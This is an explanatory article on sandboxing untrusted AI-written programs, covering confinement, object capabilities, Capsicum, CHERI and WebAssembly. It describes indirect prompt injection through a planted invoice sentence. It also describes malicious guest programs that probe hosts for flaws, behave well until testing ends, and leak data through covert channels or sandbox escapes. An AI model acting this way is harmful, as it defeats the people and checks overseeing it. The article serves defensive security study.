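# Containing untrusted AI-written software with capability-based execution environments

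## What does it mean to contain a program that nobody has understood?

In computer security, containment means running a program in an environment that limits what the program can do, whatever its code contains. The restricted program is called the guest, and the trusted program or machine that runs it is called the host. The host controls which files, network connections and other resources the guest can access. Containment developed on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran programs from customers who had no reason to trust each other. It has a new use now that AI systems write more software than people can read, and some of that software runs without anyone having understood it.

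Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI system to total the month's invoices. The system writes a program that reads a folder of invoices and writes one summary file. The bookkeeper, who does not read code, runs it. The totals look right, but a program that also deleted a folder or emailed the invoices to a stranger could have produced the same totals.

### Why reading and testing do not settle the matter

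A person could read the program before it runs, but at one software company human review has not kept up with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at the company, whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 percent of its proposed code changes as AI-authored. The number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not reverse their changes more often afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a count of reversals misses defects nobody has noticed.

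Sometimes nobody can explain the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49 percent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said less often. Similarly, 40 percent said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, while 26 percent said less common. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team discovered after the code was merged.

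Tests catch some of this but miss a good deal. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six frontier models 450 programming tasks and used separate test suites to check whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the code worked, depending on the model, but the best model passed both suites on only 25.1 percent of the tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark, SusVibes, where leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. It also found that models which program better leave fewer security faults per thousand lines, so the gap may narrow. Both studies measure carelessness, meaning weaknesses that an outsider could later exploit. They don't measure whether a program behaves well during the tests and differently afterwards. A test suite can miss such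 a program because it tries only a few of a practically unlimited number of inputs.

There is also a mathematical limit that better models will not remove. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of program behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily find out whether a program contains the word "delete", but no checker can find out, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file.

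Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes an invoice. For any program P that touches no files, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes an invoice. The new program deletes the invoice if and only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P ever finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives examples closer to office life, such as whether an AI agent's program uses only approved interfaces or stays within its refund limit. Rice's theorem covers the function that a program computes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a stronger, related result to observable behaviour, including the operations a program performs and the material it publishes while running.

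Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still approve the programs it can show are harmless and reject the rest, though it will reject some harmless ones too. Someone can also still prove a property of one particular program.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out containing a program by withholding access from it. The theorem does not apply to a property that holds for every program, which is trivial in Rice's sense. If the bookkeeper runs the invoice program in an environment that has no means of opening a network connection, then "never opens a connection" is true of every program that could run there, and nobody has to examine the code to establish it. Whether the environment really has no such means is still an engineering question.

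### Three kinds of guest

How strong the environment must be depends on what is likely to run in it. A program can do damage because it contains a mistake, because an outsider slipped in instructions, or because somebody built it to do damage.

The invoice program might contain an honest mistake, such as a clean-up step that resolves to the wrong folder and deletes last year's records. Here containment has to withstand accidents, including a runaway loop that fills the disk, and even a fairly weak barrier stops most of them. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the field much of its vocabulary, thought such barriers useful against error, but held that a mechanism a user can deliberately bypass has "little value in providing protection". An honest mistake can also lead to a deliberate attack, since careless code that reads files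 from strangers may let one of them take control of it.

Prompt injection needs no such flaw in the code. It is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls the injection indirect when the attacker supplies a document or web page instead of typing into the prompt. In the bookkeeper's case, a supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice. If the AI system reads that invoice before writing the program, the sentence may shape the code. If the finished program only adds up numbers, the sentence has no effect when the program runs, but a program that passes each invoice to a language model is exposed to injection every time it does so.

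A guest steered in this way uses authority it legitimately holds for the benefit of someone who should not have it, without needing to break through any barrier. Containment must therefore hold even when an outsider chooses how the guest uses its authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they process both instructions and data as a stream of text. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that a model handling a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. A program written under the influence of suppliers' files would then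 get only the access a supplier would get.

A guest written to do harm is the hardest to contain. It can probe the host for flaws, act harmlessly until testing is over, and signal through paths that nobody designed for communication. Containment must withstand a deliberate search for flaws, and a single flaw may be enough to defeat it. Ordinary use rarely reveals such flaws because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, it seldom includes attempts at improper access.

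The host usually cannot determine which kind of guest it is running, so *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, an online textbook chapter from AI Engineer, uses "untrusted" to describe an assumption about the program, not a judgment of its author. Planning for the worst kind of guest is cautious but takes more resources, and it may be more than necessary for a program that has no access to confidential data.

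### Lampson's confinement problem

Researchers recognized early that hostile programs are hard to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the host blocks all unauthorized access, the service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. A leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which produces visible errors such as a wrong total.

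The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data. Lampson required only that no program could pass data out, not that every program keep working under the constraint. He also observed that confinement is a condition the host imposes on a run, "not an intrinsic property of a program". The problem can therefore have a solution even though Rice's theorem rules out a general test for leaky programs.

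Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the kind of channel that carries them.

| Channel | What it is | Lampson's example | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the system keeps that the guest can write and an outsider can read | A temporary file, or the locked state of a file | A scratch file left in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | An output that the guest is supposed to produce | The bill for the service | The summary file, with data hidden in its wording or layout |
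| Covert | A path not meant for communication at all | The load that the guest puts on the machine | Bursts of heavy computation that a neighbouring program can notice |

Later writers usually count storage channels as covert channels too. A side channel is a related kind of path, such as timing, by which a computation reveals information its owner did not intend to reveal.

To prevent leaks, Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak anything, but he thought this total isolation quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the supervisor, now called the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call trusted programs, and untrusted ones if they were confined too. The customer must determine everything the program sends through legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor must enforce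 this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk traffic. Lampson warned that enforcement might take a lot of computing resources. Customers who could tolerate some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting how much information a channel can carry. He also thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's definition of confinement covers only information. The term is now often used more broadly, to mean that a guest can pass information and cause effects only through the channels the host gave it.

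### Authority

Authority is everything a program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. It is wider than permission, which covers only what the program may do itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difference by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a file X. The answer depends on whether he has access now, whether he may change the rule about who has access, and whether he may change the rule about who may change that rule. Similarly, if the invoice program has no network access but can write to a folder whose contents a mail program sends out, the invoice program has authority to send mail.

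On most personal computers a program gets its authority from the account of the person who started it. This is ambient authority: the program has it without anyone having handed it over for the task. AI Engineer describes how much comes along on Linux, where a newly started program normally keeps the user's identity and group memberships, the settings passed to it (which may include passwords) and many of the files and connections that were already open. The invoice program, run in this way with the bookkeeper's full permissions, could:

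- read every document the bookkeeper can read, including payroll files and saved login credentials;
- change, encrypt or delete those documents, the original invoices among them;
- send copies of anything it has read to any address on the internet;
- use the saved credentials to act as the bookkeeper in the firm's mail or banking systems;
- install further software, and arrange to start again at the next login;
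- connect to other machines on the office network, or use up the computer's memory and disk space.

The task needs none of this. It needs to read one folder and write one file.

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "least privilege" for the principle that every program should operate with only the privileges its job requires. Least authority extends this rule to effects a program can cause indirectly, such as through the outgoing mail folder. Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with two other principles that containment depends on. The first is that the system should deny access unless it has been explicitly granted, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to show up quickly as a refusal, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. The second is that the system must check every access to every object.

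Capabilities are one way to make explicit grants. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The host can also weaken a capability before handing it over, for instance by limiting it to read-only access to the invoice folder. This is called attenuation. Object-capability languages build this arrangement into the language itself.

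A sandbox is an execution environment that enforces limits on a guest, whatever code the guest contains. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for those limits to hold. For the invoice program, it could include the processor, the operating system, the sandbox software and the code that sets up the sandbox. An escape is a failure of enforcement that lets the guest act outside its limits.

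### The claim and its conditions

The central claim of capability-based containment is that the authority given to a guest limits the harm it can do, provided that enforcement is correct, hidden channels are negligible and the granted authority is itself harmless.

This claim is useful because it doesn't depend on the guest's code. Let A be the set of everything that the granted authority permits. If enforcement is correct and nothing leaks through hidden channels, the worst possible outcome is the worst thing in A, whether the program is honest, steered or malicious. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to understand A. For the invoice program, A consists of reading one folder, writing one file and using a limited amount of computing time, and a bookkeeper can understand this without reading any code.

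Researchers have proved versions of this claim. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a paper on add-on packages for AI agents, draws on an earlier result by Maffeis and colleagues that untrusted code in a suitably restricted form of JavaScript is confined to the authority explicitly passed to it. The 2026 paper calls its own run-time guarantee a design theorem, meaning that it specifies what a correct sandbox would have to provide, but someone still has to build the sandbox.

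Containment therefore depends heavily on whether the limits are enforced correctly. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on the actions of AI agents, but its theorem does not cover ambient file and network access, faults in the language runtime and the operating system's kernel, or hardware faults unless the verified boundary mediates them. Any of these could let a guest program exceed a limit that is sound in theory.

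Hidden channels need a separate condition because correct enforcement does not remove them. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. In the invoice job, this matters only if another program with a route to the outside can observe the machine while the guest runs.

The condition on the granted authority is the easiest to overlook. The invoice program must be able to write the summary, so it can write a false one that replaces a supplier's bank account number with somebody else's. Every limit still holds, but if the bookkeeper pays from the summary, the money goes to the wrong account.

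## How do object capabilities limit what a program can do?

Under ambient authority, an invoice program can open the payroll file by name alone, because the operating system checks only whether the user's account has access. In an object-capability system, the program needs a reference to the file, not just its name, and it can get that reference only from something that already has one.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the basis of this design in 1966. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) restates it in terms of object-oriented programming. An object combines code with private state, which consists of references to other objects. Objects affect each other only by sending messages along references, and a message can carry further references. Files, network connections and clocks are objects too. A capability is a reference to anything except plain data such as numbers and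 text. A program may hold any number it can compute because, within the model, a number gives no access to anything.

### Four ways to get a reference

A program can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: it already holds the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: it creates an object and receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references at birth.
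- Introduction: an object that holds references to both the program and a third object sends the program a message containing the reference to the third.

These rules limit where references can spread. Suppose that the objects in a system form two groups, with no reference from either group to the other. A new object joins its creator's group, because all its references come from there. In an introduction, the sender already holds references to both the recipient and the object being introduced, so all three belong to the same group. Therefore, no sequence of steps can create a reference between the groups. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The argument doesn't depend on what the objects' code does, so it applies even to a guest whose code nobody has read.

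Any object that holds a reference to the guest can send it new references, so the host has to consider which objects can send the guest messages as well as which references the guest already holds.

### What the invoice program can touch

Suppose the host runs the invoice program in an object-capability language, and the folder holds 40 invoices. A small trusted program, the launcher, starts with a reference to the whole file system. It creates two objects:

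- The invoice reader holds a private reference to the invoice folder. It can list the invoices and return the text of any one of them.
- The summary writer holds a private reference to the summary file. It replaces the file's contents with whatever text it receives.

The launcher then creates the guest and gives it references to the reader and the writer. In the resulting graph, two arrows lead out of the guest, one to each of these objects. Another arrow leads from the reader to the folder, and another from the writer to the summary file. No arrow leads from any of them to the network, the mail program or the payroll. With its two references, the guest can therefore read 40 files and change one.

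This count relies on knowing how the trusted objects behave. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a bound based only on the arrangement of references from a tighter one that also uses the known behaviour of some objects. The arrangement alone would give a useless bound here, because the launcher can reach every file and could pass any of them to the guest. If we know that the launcher passes on only the reader and the writer, the guest can at most gain full control of the invoice folder and the summary file, since the reader and the writer could hand over the references they hold. If we also know that the reader and the writer never hand over those references, we get the count above. This reasoning requires someone to understand the launcher, the reader and the writer, which are all short programs, but not the guest.

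The gap between permission and authority complicates audits. The guest has no permission to use the invoice files, but it can learn their contents because the reader fetches their text. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer should be able to list every program with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would cover only permissions. It would include the reader but omit the guest, even though the guest may have read every invoice.

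### Weakening and withdrawing access

The invoice reader is an example of attenuation. Since the restriction is itself a program, it can enforce almost any rule a programmer can write. For example, the reader could release only this month's invoices or stop after a hundred requests.

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010), which describes a restricted form of Java, gives the example of a log that other code can add to but not alter. The log object keeps its text private and offers one operation, which appends a line. If the rest of the program follows Joe-E's rules, a reviewer can read the ten or so lines that define the log and confirm that nobody can erase an entry. In a second example, a currency for an online game, a purse object can move money to and from other purses, but only code that holds a separate currency object can create new money.

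Withdrawing access takes more work, because nobody can remove a reference from an object that holds it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points to a solution David Redell described in 1974, in reply to researchers who had concluded that capability systems cannot revoke access at all. The launcher gives the guest a reference to a forwarding object instead of a direct reference to the invoice reader. The forwarder passes every message on to the reader, and the launcher keeps a second object that works as a switch. When the launcher turns the switch off, the forwarder drops its link to the reader. The guest still holds its reference to the forwarder but can no longer use it to reach the reader, and neither can any program the guest has shared it with.

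Revocation does not erase what the guest has already read. It also fails if the object behind the forwarder gives out direct references. If the reader returned an object for each invoice instead of the invoice's text, the guest could collect 40 such objects and keep using them after the launcher turned off the switch. Programmers prevent this with a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in another forwarder controlled by the same switch.

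### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operating system gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The licence allowed the compiler to open that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

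The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one to use. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because some users could legitimately send output to that directory, which also held other sensitive files. The company added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

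With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user supplies a reference to the file for debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no reference to that file to supply. The compiler writes statistics through one reference and debugging output through the other, so it cannot mix up the two authorities by accident. Miller and colleagues call the underlying property "no designation without authority", meaning that nobody can point a program at a resource without also supplying the right to use it. They argue that access lists, which most operating systems use, can't have this property. An access list is stored with the file and specifies which accounts may use it, so a program needs a separate way to identify the file.

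When a user types the Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names as text, without permission to open the files. As Miller and Shapiro explain, the program must therefore be able to open any file the user might name, so the least authority it needs to work covers all the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to the program already open. `cat` makes the same copy but needs access to only those two files.

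Miller and colleagues warn that a program using capabilities can still become confused if it collects references from several parties and tries each one until something works. Capabilities also do not help when an attacker influences what a program writes rather than where it writes, for example by getting it to put a false account number in the invoice summary.

### What the language has to forbid

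The model holds only if objects have no other way to affect each other. Most programming languages provide several.

In C++, a program can turn a number into a pointer, which is a reference to a place in memory, so a guest could make a reference that nobody gave it. An object-capability language therefore has to be memory-safe, meaning that programs can get references only by creating objects or receiving existing references.

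Mutable global variables are another problem. If two guests can both write to the same variable, they can exchange information even though neither holds a reference to the other. Global data and everything it refers to must therefore be immutable.

Standard libraries usually give powerful functions to all code. In Java, any code can create a file object from a name and use it to read, change or delete that file, unless a separate security mechanism prevents it. Restricting a program's references achieves little while such functions remain available.

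Finally, many languages have reflection, which lets a program examine and change its own parts while it runs. Java's reflection can override the protection on an object's private data. A guest could use it to take the folder reference out of the invoice reader and bypass the reader's restrictions.

The table shows how three languages close off these routes.

| Route | E | Joe-E | Hardened JavaScript |
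|---|---|---|---|
| Forged references | The language has no way to make them | Java is memory-safe, and Joe-E bans methods written outside Java | JavaScript has no way to make them |
| Changeable global data | A new object gets its state only from its creator | Global variables must be immutable, including everything they refer to | A `lockdown` step freezes the shared built-in objects |
| Powerful libraries | Programs get only an approved part of the Java library | Programs get only an approved part of the Java library | New compartments get no functions for files, networks or clocks |
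| Access to private state | Only an object's own methods can reach it | Joe-E withholds the reflection features that expose it | Functions can keep variables that no outside code can reach |

### E

E's designers built it around capabilities from the start. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the wider aim as letting separately written programs cooperate while minimizing the ways they can damage each other.

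Miller and Shapiro show how E can confine a program from an untrusted source. In their example, a customer wants to use a manufacturer's calculator without revealing financial data to the manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies the calculator's code as text in an object called a factory. The customer uses the factory to create a calculator and supplies all the calculator's references. E lets the customer check that the object is a factory of the expected kind, which contains only code and no references of its own. The calculator therefore starts with no link to its manufacturer, and the customer does not need to inspect its code.

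This arrangement suits an AI-written guest because the AI system supplies the code and the host supplies every reference. The method works only when the host itself creates the running program. If the manufacturer offered the calculator as a service on its own website, the customer could not tell what else the calculator was connected to.

### Joe-E

Every Joe-E program is also a Java program, but a tool called the verifier rejects any source file that breaks Joe-E's extra rules. Some of these rules block less obvious ways for a capability to reach the wrong code. In Java, for example, an error report can contain a reference, and the report passes up through the calling code until something handles it. Joe-E therefore requires error reports to be immutable. It also stops code from continuing after a serious failure, such as running out of memory, because the failure may have left another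 object half updated.

The hardest part was deciding which parts of the Java library to allow, which Mettler and colleagues call taming. For example, a Java file object can supply the folder that contains it. A program with access to one file could use this function repeatedly to reach higher folders until it controlled the whole disk, so Joe-E leaves it out. The team checked functions one by one and excluded any they were unsure about. They still accept that they may have allowed something unsafe, and call the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach". They had reason to be cautious, because a security review had found unsafe functions on E's approved list.

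Mettler and colleagues also show that a useful program may need few capabilities or none. They describe an image viewer that runs decoders from untrusted sources. A decoder receives an image file as a series of numbers and returns a picture as another series. Joe-E guarantees that the decoder cannot keep anything from one image to the next or affect anything else, so the worst result is a wrong picture. The invoice job could work the same way. The launcher would read the invoices, pass their text to the guest, and write the guest's reply to the summary file. The guest would need no capabilities, though it could still return a wrong total.

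Joe-E does not limit how much processing time or memory a guest uses, so the host needs another way to stop a runaway program. It also offers little help with existing software, since most Java code breaks its rules. That matters less for AI-written code, because the AI can follow the rules from the start. But if an application combines Joe-E with ordinary Java, the ordinary Java can bypass the restrictions, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

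### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript applies the object-capability model to a language most web developers already use. Endo, the open-source project behind it, lists the software companies Agoric and MetaMask as users. They use it to run third-party plug-ins or smart contracts and to limit the damage from compromised software packages.

The host first calls `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript programs share. Without this step, one program could change how lists work for every other program. The host then creates a compartment, a separate environment with its own global variables, and runs the guest inside it. The compartment has no access to files or the network unless the host supplies it. Before sharing an object, the host freezes it with `harden`. Other code then can't alter the object's methods, but those methods can still change hidden data, such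 as the current count in a counter.

According to the documentation for *SES*, the software that adds these features to ordinary JavaScript, a guest in a new compartment cannot perform any input or output or measure time. Compartments also lack JavaScript's built-in random-number function. Programs that share a random-number generator can use it to communicate, because each call changes what the others receive next. The guest can still run forever and use any amount of memory. In Apple's JavaScriptCore engine, it may also be able to see details of the calling code, including how the host has arranged its files.

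According to the documentation, a guest with no further access can do little more than calculate. A host that grants capabilities is responsible for what they allow. For instance, if the host gives two guests the same mutable collection, they can use it to communicate, even if the host has frozen the collection object. The guarantees also depend on the JavaScript engine, the operating system, the hardware and any code that ran before `lockdown`.

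### Boebert's objection

Many researchers came to believe that capability systems cannot keep information confined. Miller and colleagues trace this belief largely to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert about rules for classified information. Under these rules, a program may read information only at or below its own clearance level and write only at or above it. The rule on writing, known as the \*-property or star property, is meant to stop a program with access to secrets from copying them to a lower level.

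Boebert imagined two levels, each with one program and one area of memory. The low program can read and write low memory, and can write to high memory. The high program can read and write high memory, and can read low memory. All these permissions follow the rules. As Miller and colleagues recount it, the argument then has three steps:

1. The low program takes its capability to write to low memory and stores a copy of it in low memory.
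2. The high program, which may read low memory, picks up the copy.
3. The high program can now write to low memory, so it copies secrets there.

Boebert concluded that an "unmodified" capability machine, where capabilities are the only control on access to storage, cannot enforce the star property. Others cited Boebert's paper as proof that capability systems could not solve Lampson's confinement problem.

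Miller and colleagues reply that the argument depends on a program being able to store a capability anywhere it can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. Such a system can set different permissions for moving each, and can block capabilities from crossing between levels. The high program can then read data from low memory, but not capabilities. The system still fits Boebert's definition of an unmodified machine, and Shapiro and Weber had published a formal proof in 2000 that this separation is enough.

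Miller and Shapiro give another solution, written in E. The low program gets an object that can store a whole number, and the high program gets an object that can read it. Numbers can pass from the low program to the high one but not back, and capabilities can't pass in either direction. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that the arrangement of references alone would support Boebert's argument, because the storing object might pass on anything it received, so their solution depends on how a few lines of trusted code behave.

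The reply defeats the general objection, and Boebert wrote in 2003 that the original paper was "no more than an offhand remark". Miller and colleagues accept that the argument still applies to any system that represents a capability as ordinary data, though they note that designers of some such systems have found ways around the problem. The argument matters today because passwords and access keys for online services are ordinary data, as are the large random numbers Endo uses to represent capabilities when it extends them across a network. If the invoice folder contains a key to the firm's bank account, the guest can copy the key into the summary, and anyone who reads the summary may be able to use it.

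The reply also covers only the communication that the system openly provides, since Miller and Shapiro explicitly set aside covert and side channels.

### Capabilities in operating systems and hardware

Capsicum brings capabilities to programs written in any language. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google introduced it in 2010, and it is now part of the FreeBSD operating system. It builds on file descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs use to refer to files they have opened. The operating system keeps the link between each number and its file, so a program cannot gain access by guessing a number. Capsicum lets the host limit each descriptor to certain operations, such as reading. A program can then enter capability mode, which neither it nor any program it starts can leave. In this mode, the operating system refuses requests that rely on system-wide names, such as full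 file paths and network addresses. The program can still use the descriptors it holds and open files inside a folder for which it has a descriptor. A launcher could therefore open the invoice folder for reading and the summary file for writing, enter capability mode and run the guest. Capsicum controls whole running programs, not the objects inside them, and relies on the operating system's kernel to enforce the limits.

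CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. SRI International and the University of Cambridge have developed it since 2010, and the chip designer Arm has built a prototype called Morello. An ordinary pointer on a modern computer is a 64-bit number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a 128-bit capability that also records which stretch of memory the program may use and whether it may read, write or run what is there. A separate tag bit, which programs cannot set directly, marks the capability as valid. If a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the capability can no longer be used to access memory. Fabry predicted in *Capability-Based Addressing* (1974) that tags would become the dominant way to identify capabilities. Programs can narrow a capability's range and permissions but cannot widen them. With CHERI,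 programs cannot forge references even in languages such as C, which let them treat numbers as pointers. The processor checks only memory access, so the operating system or language still has to control access to files and network connections.

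## How does a WebAssembly sandbox keep a program inside its limits?

WebAssembly (Wasm) is an instruction format for a simple imaginary computer. Wasm programs run on ordinary processors, whereas CHERI needs a special one, and they can be written in many languages, whereas Joe-E and Hardened JavaScript each work with only one. A compiler translates the guest's source code, which might be in C, Rust or Kotlin, into Wasm instructions. A program called an engine then translates those into instructions for the real processor. Web browsers contain engines, and others, such as Wasmtime and Wasmer, run guests outside the browser. Rossberg (2025) announced version 3.0 of the standard in September 2025.

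WebAssembly's imaginary computer has no instructions for opening files, sending messages, or reaching memory outside the guest program's own. The real processor can do all of these things, so the engine has to produce machine code that never does them on the guest's behalf.

### Checking the module before it runs

The guest program arrives as a module, a file that contains its functions and lists everything it needs from the host. Before running any of it, the engine validates the module, mainly by checking types. WebAssembly instructions work on a stack of values. An addition, for example, takes the top two numbers off the stack and puts back their sum. The validator works out the number and types of values on the stack at each point in a function. It rejects a module in which an addition might run with only one number on the stack, or an instruction refers to a function that doesn't exist.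 Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these checks, because they concern the module's text rather than its behavior.

According to the WebAssembly specification, a valid program can read and write only the variables, table entries and memory that it explicitly defines. It also has no undefined behaviour, whereas certain mistakes in C allow a program to do anything.

Some mistakes depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as a memory address calculated from an invoice. The engine checks for these mistakes during the run and, when it finds one, triggers a trap, which stops the guest immediately. According to W3C's *Introduction* (2025), only the host can intercept a trap. A trap does not undo what the guest has already done, so a guest stopped halfway through writing the summary leaves an incomplete file.

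### Memory and the bounds check

A guest keeps most of its data in linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero. Memory comes in pages of 65,536 bytes, so a guest with two pages has 131,072 bytes, numbered 0 to 131,071. An address is a position in this row, not a location in the machine's real memory, so the guest cannot even refer to a byte that belongs to the host.

Every read or write has to fit inside the row. Let *a* be the address the program calculates, *o* a fixed offset written into the instruction, *n* the number of bytes and *L* the length of the memory. Under the rules of WebAssembly, the guest traps if

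*a* + *o* + *n* > *L*.

A four-byte read at address 131,070 with no offset makes the guest traps because 131,070 + 0 + 4 = 131,074, which exceeds the memory's size of 131,072 bytes. The guest receives none of the four bytes, even though the first two are inside its memory. The last address at which a four-byte read succeeds is 131,068. Mistakes are easy to make near the end of memory, and Wasmtime's tests include reads that start inside the memory and run past its end.

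The engine must also add the address and offset without overflow. Suppose the address is 4,294,967,295, the largest that fits in 32 bits, and the offset is 8. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum wraps round to 7, which looks like a valid address. The standard therefore requires the engine to use the exact sum, 4,294,967,303, which fails the bounds check.

A guest can ask for more pages of memory while it runs. The request must fail if it would exceed any maximum set for that memory, and the host may refuse it for other reasons, such as a shortage of real memory.

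Comparing numbers at every read and write would slow a program down, so engines have the processor do most of the checking. An operating system lets a program reserve a range of addresses without assigning real memory to them. If the program tries to use one of these addresses, the processor raises a fault. Firefox uses this on 64-bit machines with enough address space (Mozilla, 2021). For each memory with 32-bit addresses, it reserves 4 GiB plus an extra stretch called a guard region, however little memory the guest has. A 32-bit address cannot go beyond 4 GiB, so every address the guest can calculate falls within the reservation. In the two-page example, only the first 131,072 bytes are accessible. The read at 131,070 extends into the inaccessible part, so the processor faults and Firefox turns the fault into a trap. The processor checks access permissions on every read anyway, so the bounds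 check adds almost no work.

The guard region catches accesses that an offset pushes past the 4 GiB mark. If the offset is too large for the guard region to catch, Firefox compares the address with the memory's size before the access. It also does this for all memories with 64-bit addresses, which WebAssembly 3.0 added, because the full 64-bit range is too large to reserve.

Wasmtime also relies on faults by default. Wasmtime's *Security* describes a second guard region of 2 GB, placed before the memory. Correct machine code never touches this region. It is there in case a bug in Wasmtime's compiler makes the processor treat a large positive offset as negative.

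### Controlling where the program can jump

Memory checks would achieve little if the guest could jump past them into other machine code. This can happen in an ordinary C program because each function's return address is stored in the same memory as the program's data, so data that overruns its space can overwrite the address and send the processor somewhere else.

WebAssembly has no instruction that jumps to a numbered address. A branch can go only to the start or end of an enclosing block, and an ordinary call identifies a function by its position in the module's list of functions. The validator checks these branches and calls before the program runs. The engine keeps return addresses outside linear memory, so the guest cannot read or change them. The guest also cannot change its own compiled code.

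Programs sometimes choose which function to call while they run. The invoice program might have one function for reading PDF files and another for spreadsheets, and pick between them for each invoice. The module lists such functions in a table, and the guest supplies a position in that table. Before making the call, the engine checks that the position exists, that it isn't empty, and that the function there takes and returns the types the calling code expects. If the table has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, a call to entry 8 traps. Version 3.0 adds typed function references, which let the validator check the type before the program runs, so the engine only has to check that the reference isn't empty.

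All of this assumes that the engine is correct, as fitzgen (2022) points out in *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime*, and engines do have flaws. *What is considered a security vulnerability?* explains which flaws Wasmtime's developers treat as security failures. These include letting a guest access memory outside its own or use a system resource without the matching capability. A wrong result does not count if the guest stays inside the sandbox.

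### Imports are the only way out

On its own, a WebAssembly module can only calculate. W3C describes functions imported from the host as the module's only way to interact with its surroundings. The host decides which functions to supply when it starts the module. If none of them can open a network connection, the module can't open one, whatever code it contains.

The functions the host supplies are ordinary host code that WebAssembly's rules do not restrict, so they are part of the trusted computing base. For example, when a guest calls a host function to get the text of an invoice, it passes an address in linear memory where the text should go. The host function has to check that the text will fit there, because the function can write anywhere in the host program's memory.

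### WASI and the component model

WASI standardizes the functions that hosts provide, so compilers can produce guests that run across hosts. Version 0.1 is still the most widely supported, according to WASI's release notes. Version 0.2 followed in January 2024, and version 0.3 in June 2026.

In WASI 0.1, the host opens certain folders before the guest starts and gives it a numbered handle, or descriptor, for each one. To open a file, the guest must supply a folder's handle and a path relative to that folder.

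As with Capsicum's file descriptors, the guest gains nothing by guessing a number. Rust Digger's *Path resolution*, a copy of WASI's technical notes, warns that the operating system's usual function for opening files will follow a path out of the folder, so the engine has to check the path itself to keep the guest inside. It checks each time the guest opens a file, not just when somebody creates a link, because another program may have changed the folder in the meantime.

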